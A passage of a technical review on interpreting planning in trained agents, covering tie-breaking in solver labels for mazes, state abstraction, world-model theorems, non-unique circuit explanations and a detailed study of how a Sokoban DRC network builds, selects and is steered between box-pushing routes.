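The tie-breaking rule can be harder to learn than the task. Nolte, Kitouni and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Navigate Mazes With Multi-Step Prediction*, trained a small transformer on the paths from the same fixed dataset, without the search records. It matched the label in 98.5% of 10×10 mazes, 95.2% of 20×20 mazes and 85.5% of 30×30 mazes. In two of the failures they illustrate, the network gave a shortest path that differed from the label. They suggest that it had not learned how the dataset breaks ties. About half of all its failures contained errors that made the answer unreadable as a path, so ties can explain at most the other half.

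In a second dataset, Lehnert and colleagues had the search break ties at random and consider neighbouring squares in random order. They could no longer require an exact match, so they let each network try every maze 64 times and counted a success if any attempt contained an optimal path. As they note, this gives higher numbers. The test is more lenient mostly because it allows 64 attempts, not because it accepts every shortest path. If a network finds an optimal path on 5% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or about 96%. The difference between the scores on the two datasets therefore doesn't measure how much ties matter. To isolate the effect of ties, a researcher would score the same single attempt twice, once by exact match and once by accepting any shortest path, as the Maze-Hard comparisons do.

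Even when the path is unique, the search record can have ties, because two runs of A\* can consider squares in a different order and return the same route. A researcher who looks for a copy of the solver's search in a network's activations therefore has many more equally good records to choose from than one who looks only for the next move. *Library of Layers (LoL)* (2026) avoids these ties by design. Its 8×8 mazes have no loops, and each of five strategies, including A\* search and dead-end filling, reaches the solution by exactly one sequence of steps.

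### Accepting every best move, or keeping only one

Set-valued labels prevent the false negative on the grid, where they raise the score of a perfect reading of the right-first agent from 40% or 70% to 100%. They also make the test easier. A random guess among the four directions scores 40%, up from 25% with a single label, because (9 × 2/4 + 6 × 1/4)/15 = 0.4. The best constant guess scores 80%, so a probe could score 85% and still have learned almost nothing.

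Set-valued labels also don't eliminate the false positive. The probe that predicts the up-first route scores 100% on them, just like the probe that reads the agent's actual moves. A perfect score therefore shows that a probe predicts good moves, but not that it predicts the agent's moves.

Accepting every best square can be even more lenient than accepting every best move. On the open 4×4 grid, each of the 16 squares lies on at least one of the 20 shortest paths. Dead-end filling leaves every square open because none is a dead end. If each square is labeled by whether any shortest path crosses it, dead-end filling gets a perfect score without computing any distances.

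A more demanding test is to probe separately for whether up is a best move and whether right is. Each label has one correct answer even when the moves tie, and a probe that predicts both correctly on every square has decoded more than the agent's next move. But an agent can play optimally without representing the whole set of optimal moves. The right-first agent only needs to represent whether it has reached the right-hand column, so a probe's failure to decode from its activations whether up would have been equally good isn't evidence of poor planning.

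The other common remedy is to keep only positions with one best move. The ceiling is then 100% for an optimal agent, and all tie-breaking rules give the same labels. But those positions may not resemble the rest. On the grid, the filter keeps only the six squares along the top and right edges, which average two steps from the goal, while the nine removed squares average four. The filter also removes every square on which a right-first agent and an up-first agent behave differently.

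Ivanitskiy and colleagues trained their simpler model on mazes whose corridors never fork, and studied which parts of the network raised the probability of the correct next square. The correct square was always unique, so ties could not confuse the results. But the lack of forks also left the model only one decision, the first choice of direction. As they point out, the rest of the task requires only following a corridor and recognising the start and the goal.

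Avoiding loops altogether excludes more mazes than filtering for a single shortest path. A maze with a loop whose sides are unequal in length can still have one shortest path, and it distinguishes dead-end filling from a real search for the shortest route. On a test set without loops, DT-Net would have looked like a general maze solver. Changing the test set also makes results harder to compare. *Energy-Based Reasoners* notes that two other groups report scores on a revised benchmark, Maze-Unique, which are not directly comparable with scores on the original.

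In chess, the filter supports claims about only some positions. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 single-solution puzzles and kept the 22,500 or so that their network solved and a weaker one did not. In 83% of the puzzles they kept, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures a sacrificed piece. The figure for the original puzzles is 47%. The results were weaker where the two squares differed. Jenner and colleagues claim only that the network looks ahead in certain positions, and their data do not cover quiet positions with several reasonable moves. Probing for later moves in a plan also requires those moves to be unique, which a single winning first move does not guarantee.

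Ties can also be worth studying in themselves, because an agent's choice among equally good options reflects its own preferences rather than the task's demands. *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (2026) uses mazes in which all the valid paths have the same length. It describes each path by its number of turns, how many of its steps other valid paths share, and how close it stays to the goal. On the 4×4 grid, the right-first agent's path has one turn, and the path that alternates between right and up has five. A researcher who had measured such a preference could use it as the solver's tie-breaking rule, and the labels would then match the agent on every square. However, part of that agreement would arise because the researcher chose the rule after watching the agent play.

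## Does good play determine what an agent computes?

An agent that matches the solver's move in every position may compute much less than the solver, because the solver gives the same move for many different positions.

### Positions that an agent can treat alike

In the room of nine squares, suppose the goal is always on c3. An agent that goes right until it reaches column c, and then up, plays perfectly from each of the other eight squares. The optimal value is −4 on a1 and −1 on b3, but right is a best move on both, so the agent can treat them as the same position and still play perfectly. Like the right-first agent on the 4×4 grid, it only needs to detect whether it is in the last column.

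Researchers call this merging of positions state abstraction. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) brought earlier definitions into one framework, which *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* summarises as five types. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical description of an environment like the room.) The types differ in what merged positions must have in common. If they need only share a best move, the eight squares fall into two groups, which is all that optimal play requires. If that move must also have the same value across merged squares, there are six groups, and if every legal move must, no two squares can merge.

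If the agent's activations contained nothing except whether it is in column c, the best possible probe for the solver's values would explain only 20% of their variance, although every move is optimal. A researcher could correctly conclude from this that the agent does not track its distance from the goal, but not that it cannot find the shortest way there.

The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. If the activations still contain the column number x and the row number y, a linear probe will recover the optimal value perfectly, because that value is x + y − 6 on every square. A baseline probe on the raw input would do just as well.

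Many agents, including AlphaZero, also have an output trained to predict the value of the position. If this output is exactly right in the room, the activations that feed it have to separate a1 from b3, and the network as a whole has to distinguish the six groups. It still doesn't have to compute the values of the moves it rejects. If the reward is one point for reaching the goal, with no penalty for delay, every square has the value 1 and the extra output requires no further distinctions. The two outputs can also disagree. In one of the Leela endgames described earlier, they favoured different king moves.

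Once an agent has a good policy, it can merge positions that share a best move without playing worse, but merging them during training can make a good policy harder to learn. Suppose an agent can enter either of two positions, and moving right is best in both. After that move, it wins 90% of the time from one position and 10% from the other. If it has merged them and learns a single average value, it cannot tell which one to enter. Training that relies on value estimates therefore tends to keep apart some positions that the finished policy could merge. Training a network only to copy a solver's moves does not have this effect.

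### When good play does require a model

An agent that can reach any goal it is given needs to know much more than the agent that always heads for c3. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this claim, which is that the policy of a sufficiently capable agent determines an approximate model of its environment. Such a model estimates the probability P that a given move in a given position leads to a given next position.

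The theorem covers agents that receive a goal along with the position. A goal can be a sequence, such as reaching b1 at some point and then landing on c1 with the next move, or a choice between several sequences. Its depth n is the number of steps in its longest sequence. For every goal up to that depth, the agent must succeed with at least 1 − δ times the highest possible probability, where δ is its failure rate. The environment must have finitely many positions, fixed rules and some way to get from any position to any other. The agent must see the whole position and must not choose its moves at random. The error in each estimated probability is then at most

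√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a move that works half the time and an agent with a failure rate of 10%, the error is at most 0.075 at a depth of 101 and 0.0075 at a depth of 10,001. Even with a failure rate of 90%, the error at the greater depth is at most 0.022. An agent with any fixed success rate above zero on very long tasks must therefore have an accurate model.

In the proof, a researcher extracts the agent's model by offering it bets. Suppose the floor of the room is slippery, so that going right from b1 reaches c1 with probability 0.7 and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. The researcher tells the agent to try this move ten times, returning to b1 whenever it has left. The agent first moves up to bet that it will reach c1 at most r times, or left to bet that it will reach c1 more than r times. When r is 6, left is the better bet, with a 65% chance of success. When r is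 7, up is better, with a 62% chance. An optimal agent therefore switches from left to up between these two values, so the researcher can infer that the probability is between about 0.65 and 0.74. More attempts would narrow the range. An agent with a failure rate of 40% could choose either bet when r is 7, which makes the estimate less precise.

Richens and colleagues tested the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 positions and five moves. Their agents failed completely at some goals of every depth, so the theorem gave no guarantee for these agents. The average error of the recovered model still fell in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

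The procedure recovers the environment's rules. In a game where each move has only one possible result, P is always 0 or 1 and the error bound is zero, so the agent's choices reveal exactly where each move leads. They do not reveal whether the agent computes values or searches through future positions, because a huge table that lists the right move for every goal and position would satisfy the theorem without planning. Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. A probe could also miss the model, because the procedure compares choices across many goals, while a probe usually reads the activations for one goal at a time.

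Many game-playing agents fall outside the theorem. An agent trained for one goal, such as winning at chess, need not be able to achieve others. The agent that always heads for c3 never goes left, so its moves would be the same if going left kept it where it was. Short-sighted agents also fall outside the theorem. Richens and colleagues proved that an agent can be optimal for every goal about the next position without its policy revealing anything about the probabilities. To land on c1, such an agent only needs to know which move is most likely to get there. It would choose the same move whether the chances were 90% and 20% or 30% and 20%.

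A single game of chess or Sokoban also fails the requirement that every position be reachable from every other, because a captured piece does not return and a box in a corner cannot be moved out. Restarting after each game may satisfy the requirement, but the goals then have to span many games.

Later work has relaxed some of the other conditions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose at random, provided their failure rate is below one half. This limit is needed because an agent that tosses a coin to choose between two bets always gets at least half the best possible chance of success, but its choices reveal nothing. Cifuentes also found a simpler set of goals, each a choice between only two sequences, for which the error falls faster, as log n / n.

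The theorem extends to agents that see only part of the position, and it holds even if every position looks the same to the agent. In the proof, an optimal agent chooses the better bet with its first move and then moves at random until it has made the required attempts. It knows the relevant probability but does no planning to reach b1. Cifuentes points out that the result might fail if the agent were penalized for taking time, and that an agent would not need to know the hidden environment if its goals concerned only what it observes.

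A model recovered from behaviour also depends on what the researcher assumes about the agent's competence and goals. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves that, for an agent that does poorly in the real environment, one can construct another environment in which the same behaviour counts as competent. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that behaviour alone cannot reveal both an agent's goal and its model. For example, an agent that goes right from b1 may want to reach column c, or it may want to reach column a but confuse left and right.

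### Many explanations of one network

Examining activations should narrow the possibilities, since two agents that make the same moves can differ internally. But the usual tests may accept many explanations of a single network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues studied networks small enough to check almost every candidate explanation in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025). One network computed exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. An algorithm can compute XOR by checking that at least one input is 1 but not both, or by checking whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is.

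The network had two hidden layers of three units each. The researchers first looked for circuits by deleting parts of the network and running what remained. They found 85 circuits that gave the right answer every time. They then tried to read each unit in a circuit as a logic gate and found an average of about 536 consistent readings per circuit, or 45,543 in all. Next they started instead from two algorithms, changed the network's activations, and looked for units that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

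Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches found by starting from an algorithm rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading. The counts are underestimates because the researchers left out many of the larger circuits.

Not all of these explanations are mistakes. If two parts of a network can each produce the answer, both circuits exist, and it would be wrong to claim that only one does. XOR also places few constraints on a network, since it has only four combinations of inputs. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as the number of gates rose from one to four, with no clear change after that. Giving an agent more goals has a similar effect, because each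 new task rules out some ways of doing the others.

Choosing the simplest explanation did not identify a unique one. Méloux and colleagues suggest using stricter tests that also account for the parts of the network an explanation leaves out, or combining several kinds of evidence. They also consider the more practical view that a researcher who only wants to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation. A non-unique explanation would be enough for steering an agent through a maze, but not for deciding whether the agent searches.

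The problem does not seem to disappear in larger networks. Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that circuits are also non-unique in Pythia language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that its competing circuits were not functionally interchangeable, so the choice between them matters more than it would if they all carried out the same computation. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in three families of language models and found that alternative circuits were common when a model had low confidence in its answer and less common when its confidence was high. If game-playing networks behave the same way, positions in which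 the agent has low confidence in its move would be the hardest to explain.

### Mappings that fit almost any algorithm

To compare a network with an algorithm, researchers need a mapping from activations to the algorithm's intermediate results. They can test the mapping with activation patching, by replacing the part of the activations that supposedly holds an intermediate result and checking whether the output changes as it would in the algorithm. The share of cases in which it does is the interchange-intervention accuracy. Researchers often train the mapping to maximize this accuracy.

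Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this test is empty if the mapping can take any form. For any network that solves a task, and any algorithm that gives the same answers, some mapping scores perfectly. The proof assumes that

- the possible inputs can be listed, even if the list is infinite
- every layer keeps enough information to identify the input
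- every layer has activations that would produce each possible output
- the network has enough room to match the algorithm's steps in order.

A flexible mapping can then identify the input from its activations and assign them the value the algorithm would have computed at that stage. When the researcher swaps an intermediate result, the mapping can supply new activations that make the rest of the network produce the required answer.

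The proof applies to comparisons with a solver. If the layers of a network that goes right and then up keep the agent's full position, a complicated enough mapping could align the network with a search that examines every route. The proof no longer applies to a layer that keeps only whether the agent is in column c, because that information is not enough to identify the input.

A perfect mapping might exist but be impossible to find in practice, so Sutter and colleagues trained mappings of increasing complexity. In one test, Pythia models read sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other, and had to name the recipient. The models with 31 and 70 million parameters never learned this task, but a complex mapping still aligned them with an algorithm for it. The complex mapping also reached 100% accuracy on randomly initialised models of every size. Since these models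 had learned nothing, the mapping must have supplied most of what the researchers seemed to find. Linear mappings came close to a perfect score only on the fully trained model with 410 million parameters, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own.

Allowing only linear mappings is the obvious reply, but it could miss real computations and would not rule out false positives. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) offers some support for the restriction. It notes that researchers had not yet found a pretrained large language model that stores an intermediate result of this kind in a non-linear form, though it also cites small recurrent networks that do. *Parasite Features* (2026) found linear mappings that linked unrelated features, so that changing the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural.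 The most restricted mappings it tested, which only rotate the activations, failed on tasks that needed more flexibility.

Another reply is to test the mapping on inputs unlike those used to train it. The mapping that Sutter and colleagues trained did well on new sentences with familiar names, but its accuracy was low when the names were also new. An ordinary held-out test would therefore have missed the problem. For a maze agent, the equivalent would be to fit the mapping on some layouts and test it on layouts with different walls, rather than on new starting squares in the same mazes.

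### What agreement with a solver is worth

Agreement between an agent's moves and a solver's supports one explanation of the agent over another only if the two explanations predict different amounts of agreement. For example, if the goal is always on c3, a search that always finds a best move and a rule of going right and then up are both always correct, so no amount of agreement with the solver can distinguish them.

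If the agent can start on any square except c3, and the goal can be on any of the other eight squares, the rule plays a best move in 36 of the 64 combinations, or 56%. Ten agreements in ten random combinations are then about 315 times as likely if the agent searches as they are if it follows the rule. Agreement was worthless as evidence before the goal varied, and it is now strong evidence, but only against that rule. Another rule, which moves sideways until it reaches the goal's column and then moves up or down, never disagrees with the solver in an empty room. Walls are needed to distinguish it from a search, and even then a different shortcut may still agree with the solver, as dead-end filling does in mazes without loops.

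If a researcher can choose any mapping between the network's activations and the solver's algorithm after seeing the network, the algorithm will fit whether or not the network carries it out. A successful mapping is stronger evidence if the researcher fixes its form in advance, because it could then have failed. An untrained copy of the agent provides a baseline, as it does for a probe.

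## How does a trained Sokoban agent's plan differ from a solver's?

In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, the agent can push only one box at a time and cannot pull, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. Most of the experiments below use levels with four boxes and four targets in an 8×8-square area. Without inner walls, the agent and boxes could be arranged in about 38 million ways. Taufeeque and colleagues ran A\* on similar levels, and it took between a few seconds and 15 minutes to solve each one.

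Guez and colleagues introduced a network for puzzles like Sokoban, the DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019). The version in these studies has three layers and runs through all of them three times before each move. Each layer has 32 channels, with one activation per square of the board, and the network carries these activations over from one move to the next. It learns by trial and error, earning 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for pushing a box onto a target, and losing 1 for pushing a box off a target and 0.1 for every step. It isn't trained on a solver's moves and has no simulator to test its own. Guez and colleagues found that it nevertheless solved more levels when it could process the first position several times before moving, and they took this as a sign that it plans.

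Bush et al. and Taufeeque et al. each trained a DRC and looked for the plan in its activations. Taufeeque et al.'s network solves 99.3% of the standard test levels and 76.6% of the harder medium-difficulty levels.

### Labels from the agent's own future

Bush and colleagues gave each square two labels, one for the agent's next step onto the square and one for the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either label can be "never". Suppose the agent will push a box from b2 to c2, then to d2, and then up to d3. The box labels are "right" for b2 and c2, "up" for d2 and "never" for the rest. After the first push, the label for b2 changes to "never", unless another box will pass through later. Taufeeque and colleagues used nearly the same labels, but their agent label is for the agent's next step off a square instead of onto it.

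The smallest probe Bush and colleagues used takes as input only one layer's 32 activations at one square. It has 160 weights, 32 for each of the five possible labels, so it has little capacity to compute a route itself. It far outperformed a probe given the raw position. Adding the eight neighbouring squares to both probes' inputs helped the raw-position probe a lot but made little difference to the activation probe. This suggests that the network stores each part of its plan at the square it concerns.

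Taufeeque and colleagues tested their probes on hard levels and excluded the first five moves of each episode, when the plan is still forming. Their probe for box movements had an F1 score of 86.4%, and it predicted at least 90% of pushes correctly 50 moves ahead. The probe for the agent's movements scored 72.3%. They report no raw-position baseline with these scores. A box probe on a ResNet, a network without memory that recomputes its plan at every move, scored 84.5% on medium levels.

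The box labels remove ties over the order in which boxes are pushed. If four boxes have separate routes, the agent can push them along those routes in 24 orders. A solver that counts only pushes treats all 24 as equally good, so a random choice among them would match the agent's order about 4% of the time. The box labels are the same for all 24 because each square records only the next push off it. The labels for the agent's own movements still depend on the order.

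Even if every optimal plan counted as correct, many disagreements with a solver would remain, because the agent often plays imperfectly. Taufeeque and colleagues tested it on medium levels with and without six thinking steps, which are extra rounds of computation on the first position before the agent can move. Without them, it failed to solve 23% of the levels. It solved another 19% but earned less reward than it did with the thinking steps, so those solutions cannot have been optimal. No optimal plan would therefore have matched what the agent did in at least 42% of the levels. A low probe score against the solver's plan could simply reflect these differences.

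Behavioural labels miss plans that the agent drops. In one level, the box probe at first showed a route that took the fourth box down and to the right, but the agent later pushed it another way. The early route counts as a probe error, although the network may have been planning that route at the time.

### How the network builds a route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, inspected all 96 channels of the same network by hand instead of relying on trained probes. They identified 59 that hold parts of the plan and called them path channels. In a box-right channel, for example, a high activation on b2 means the agent will push a box on b2 to the right. Short-term channels cover roughly the next ten moves, and long-term channels cover later ones. If two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel holds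 the second push until the agent has made the first.

To check this division, the researchers erased what the path channels had carried over from the previous move, and the network's solve rate on medium levels fell by 57.6%. Erasing the memory of the other 37 channels lowered it by only 10.5%. The larger number of path channels does not explain the difference, because erasing the memory of just 37 of them, chosen at random, still lowered the solve rate by 41.3%.

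The network builds its routes with kernels, which are small grids of weights that a layer applies at every square to combine its activations with those of its neighbours. Suppose that a box stands on a2 in a straight corridor and its target is g2. A complete plan needs a high activation in the box-right channel on each of the six squares from a2 to f2. In a simplified version, the process runs as follows:

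1. Kernels that respond to boxes and targets activate the channel on a2, where the box is, and on f2, from which a push to the right would reach the target.
2. A forward kernel activates b2, because a push from a2 would bring the box there. At the same time, a backward kernel activates e2, because a box has to pass through e2 to reach f2 from the left.
3. The same two kernels activate c2 and d2, and the halves of the route meet.

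Extending the route from both ends takes two rounds here, while extending it only from the box would take five. Other kernels extend the route around corners by passing activation from the channel for one direction to the channel for another. These kernels have smaller weights, so a route tends to continue straight until something blocks it. Walls and targets add negative activation, which stops the route from running through them.

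Negative activation also lets the network abandon a dead end. In one 20×20 level, a route extending backward from the target reached a junction, continued straight up, and hit a wall. It then turned and hit a second wall. Negative activation spread back along the route and weakened it. The network then took the other branch at the junction, which led to the box. When the researchers forced the activations at the second wall to be positive, the network kept the bad route and drew it straight through the wall.

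They repeated this test on 512 levels, in places where part of a plan had suddenly weakened next to a square with negative activation. Making that activation positive prevented the weakening in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. They suggest that the short-term figure is lower because negative activations in those channels also have other uses.

One of these uses is to choose between competing routes. The short-term channels for different directions suppress one another on the same square, so that soon only the strongest stays active. Taufeeque and colleagues call this a winner-takes-all mechanism. Other channels then compute where the agent has to walk to make each push, and a final group selects the next move.

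The researchers found the same kinds of channels and extension kernels in four more networks they trained from different random starting points. Most of these also showed the winner-takes-all pattern. The account does not yet explain what determines when the network switches from working on one box to another.

A\* could return the same route, but it would find it very differently.

| | A\* | The DRC network |
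|---|---|---|
| What it extends | Sequences of complete positions, including every box and the agent | Routes for boxes, one square at a time |
| Where it starts | The current position | The boxes and the targets |
| What it extends next | The position with the lowest total of steps taken and estimated steps remaining | All active routes at once |
| How it drops a route | It leaves a position unexplored while others look cheaper | Obstacles and stronger routes suppress it |
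| Whether it finds the shortest plan | Yes, if its estimate is never too high | Often, but with no guarantee |

The network usually chooses the shorter of two routes, but it does not seem to compare their lengths. It normally chooses the shorter one because that route connects box and target first. Taufeeque and colleagues showed this in a level with routes of 13 and 7 squares. When they set the network's starting activations so that each route was missing two squares, it chose the longer one. When the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter. In ordinary levels, where neither route is partly planned at the start, a solver's labels would usually match the network's choice, and a researcher could easily conclude that the network had computed the distances.

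This account also explains some failures. In their first study, Taufeeque and colleagues made levels with one long zigzag corridor, which is easy for a solver. The network solved these levels up to 15×15 but failed on all larger ones. The later study found that activations fade as a route gets longer, and that multiplying the weights that update the network's memory by 1.2 let it solve zigzag levels up to 25×25. The network already had a procedure that worked on larger boards, rather than only memorised patterns from small ones, but the signal was too weak to reach the end of the route.

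### Two equally good routes

In one test level, the agent could push a box down and then right, or right and then down, and both routes were equally short. Both appeared in the path channels almost immediately, with similar activations. Within the first few moves, the winner-takes-all mechanism had selected the route that went down first, because the weights by which the down channels strengthen themselves are slightly larger than those for the right channels. When the researchers cut the connections between the two sets of channels, both routes stayed active.

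So the network has its own tie-breaking rule, at least in this level. A researcher who used a sideways-first solver would have seen only a mismatch, and missed that the network also represented the solver's route until the other route suppressed it. But the network's rule is less consistent than a solver's. Taufeeque and colleagues report that moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing an obstacle, can change which plan the network settles on for no apparent reason.

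The network does not always stick to one of two equally good paths. In another level, where the agent itself had two such paths, it took three steps to the right, walked back to the start and went left. A set-valued solver label would accept the three steps right and the whole path on the left, and mark only the three steps back as mistakes. This would locate the error but not explain it. The agent had probably turned back because its plan was unstable, since editing the activations could lock it into either path.

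### Walking in circles

The agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box and ends up where it started. Taufeeque and colleagues call this pacing. They recorded 13,702 such circles on medium levels, and most began within the first five moves.

A circle of N steps leaves everything as it was, so it wastes N steps and lowers the agent's score by 0.1 × N points. A solver that grades each move separately would mark at least half of the N moves as mistakes. The agent can undo any step that moves no box, so such a step lengthens the shortest remaining solution by at most one, while a best move always shortens it by one. The shortest solution has the same length at the beginning and end of the circle, so each best move must be offset by at least one move that lengthens it. A researcher who used the solver to grade the opening moves could easily conclude that the agent was wandering aimlessly.

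The solver assumes perfect play after each move, so it places no value on time spent working out a plan. An agent with an unfinished plan may do better to wait than to risk a push that it cannot undo. Six steps of pacing lose 0.6 points, and finishing a level earns 10. Without discounting, pacing would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of finishing by more than six percentage points. The real threshold is probably higher, because training also discounted later rewards by 3% per step, which reduces the value of finishing later.

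Taufeeque and colleagues found signs that the agent uses the time it spends moving in circles to improve its plan. On hard levels, the box probe's F1 score was 51.1% at the start of a circle, compared with 68.1% at the same point in other episodes, so the agent tends to circle when its plan is poor. The score rose by 0.96 percentage points per step during circles, compared with 0.60 outside them. The predicted plan also grew faster during circles, by 2.03 squares per step compared with 1.37.

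The plan's faster improvement during circles is weaker evidence than it looks, because the plan is worse when a circle starts and so has more room to improve. The gap to a perfect score was about 49 points at the start of a circle and 32 points elsewhere. Per step, the plan closed about 2.0% of that gap during circles and 1.9% outside them.

Better evidence comes from giving the agent time in other ways. Forcing it to take six thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles. In another test, the researchers made the agent stand still when it was about to walk in a circle, for as many steps as the circle would have taken. In at least 60% of levels, it then followed its original path for at least 30 moves, as one would expect if the circle had served mainly to give it time to think.

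They also trained new networks that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. As the penalty for standing still fell from 0.1 to 0.05, these networks stood still more often, but the total steps they spent standing still or circling stayed about the same. The trained agents seem to take a certain amount of time and to spend it in whichever way carries the smallest penalty.

Not every circle serves this purpose. About a quarter of the early ones still occurred with the six thinking steps, and Taufeeque and colleagues think that a small share are accidental. The agent also circles until time runs out when a level has become unsolvable. The network doesn't seem to represent that it is pacing, since a probe for whether the agent was in a circle reached an F1 score of only 31.0%, compared with 12.8% for always answering "yes". Training can favour pacing without the network representing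 it as part of a plan.

Extra thinking time helps the agent on average, but not on every level. With six thinking steps, the agent solved 6.9% of medium levels that it had previously failed, and failed 2.2% that it had previously solved. On the levels it solved only with thinking steps, the agent without them had pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early. An optimal solver's plan does not depend on how long the agent has thought, so comparing the two plans at a single moment would not show that the agent's plan was still improving.

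### Steering the agent onto another plan

Bush and colleagues tested whether the plan controls the agent's behaviour by trying to make the agent take a longer route. They built 25 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 25 in which it could push one box to its target by a short or a long route. They reflected and rotated these to produce 200 levels of each kind. Without intervention, the agent took the short route.

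At each square on the short route, they added the probe's weights for "never" to the network's activations. At the start of the long route, they added the weights for the direction that leads onto it. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with weights of similar size from randomly initialised probes.

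| Layer edited | Agent walks the long way | Same, random weights | Agent pushes the box the long way | Same, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Edits using random weights moved the agent onto the long route surprisingly often, though their success varied widely between sets of weights. The trained probes did much better in every layer, and the plan decoded by the probes after the edit had also switched to the long route.

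A solver-based score could not have shown this. The long route is worse than the short one, so every successful edit would have lowered the odds of the best move, but so would an edit that merely confused the agent. Bush and colleagues could distinguish the two cases because they had specified a suboptimal route in advance and checked that the agent completed it.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested single changes of direction on hard levels, where they had not arranged an alternative route. They edited the activations at a box's current square and checked whether the box then moved in the intended direction, which it did in 49.3% of cases on average. The edits seemed less likely to work when the push would obviously get a box stuck, so they also calculated a best-case figure. For each position, they tried all three directions the agent would not have chosen and counted a success if at least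 one worked without getting the box stuck. This raised the success rate to 82.5%.

Three attempts will succeed more often than one whether or not the network avoids bad pushes, so the higher figure is not direct evidence that it does. If each direction worked 49.3% of the time, independently of the others, at least one would work in 87% of positions. The researchers could use a solver to identify which of the three pushes leave the level solvable, then compare the success rates for safe and fatal pushes. A large difference would show that the network resists the edit because of the push's consequences, while similar rates would suggest that the edit is unreliable.

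Edits to the agent's own planned path had much less effect in these tests, 7.1% on average and 20.7% in the best case, compared with the 98.8% that Bush and colleagues achieved. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the network mainly follows its plan for the boxes and uses the agent's path as secondary guidance. The agent's path mattered more in the levels that Bush and colleagues built for their test, because the agent first had to walk to another part of the board.

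The plan can also recover from an edit. In a nearly empty level, Taufeeque and colleagues guided a box along a roundabout route for four steps. When they stopped, the network found a shorter route from there and took it. Someone who saw only the final moves would see the agent take the best route available and might conclude that the edit had never affected the plan.

In the later study, Taufeeque and colleagues edited the channels directly, succeeding 86.3% of the time with the box channels and 53.2% with the agent channels. Both rates were higher than the probes' best-case results. They argue that the probes had also picked up channels that merely correlate with the plan. Editing the channels that pass on the next move worked 99.7% of the time. Because those channels hold only the next move, the edit changes what the agent does without necessarily changing what it had planned, so the higher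 rate is not better evidence of a plan.

### Whether this counts as search

Researchers agree that the DRC forms plans and acts on them, but they have disagreed about whether it searches. For Bush and colleagues, a planning agent must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on the result. They concluded that the DRC does all three, and that its method strongly resembles bidirectional search, which works forward from the start and backward from the goal at the same time.

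Their evidence that the network evaluates its plans comes from examples in hand-made levels. In some, the network first planned to push a box through a corridor where the agent could not get behind it, then replaced this with a longer route. In others, it planned to push two boxes to one target, then sent one of them elsewhere. It also adapted its plan when the researchers added a wall during play. These examples show that the network corrects bad plans, but not how often.

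In their first study, Taufeeque and colleagues used a stricter definition of search, which requires generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the one with the highest value. They concluded, with low confidence and for two main reasons, that the network does not do this.

The network's need for thinking time did not resemble that of A\*. Levels that needed more thinking steps tended to have longer optimal solutions, but the number of thinking steps did not correlate with the number of positions A\* examined, apart from a weak correlation towards the end of the range. The researchers' A\* estimated the remaining distance by adding up how far each box was from its nearest target, ignoring walls. The number of positions A\* examines depends on that estimate, so a search with a different estimate might have correlated better, as the researchers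 acknowledge.

The other reason was that they could not find a value for each plan. A probe on a whole layer explained between 97.7% and 99.7% of the variance in the network's own estimate of its future reward. This does not show that the network evaluates plans, because a probe that saw only the average of each channel across the board did nearly as well. The researchers think both probes were probably counting the squares the agent still had to cross, since that number almost fully determines the reward. Probes on individual squares did worse and showed no sign of separate values for competing plans. A probe trained on a solver's values could have been misleading in the same way, because a count of planned squares would predict those values well in any level where the agent's plan was close to optimal.

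The later study found competing routes active at the same time, which the first study had not, and a mechanism that chooses between them. Taufeeque and colleagues now compare the activations in the path channels to an internal value function, because targets strengthen a route, obstacles weaken it and the network chooses the strongest route. They also call the network a mesa-optimiser, a learned system that pursues goals through its own internal reasoning.

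The experiment with the 13-square and 7-square routes is evidence against the comparison with a value function. The agent loses 0.1 points per step, so a true value function would favour the shorter route regardless of how much of each route the network had already built. The activations instead favoured whichever route was easier to complete. The network compares routes and rejects impossible ones, but it does not compare the rewards they would bring, so it meets the looser definition of search and only part of the stricter one.

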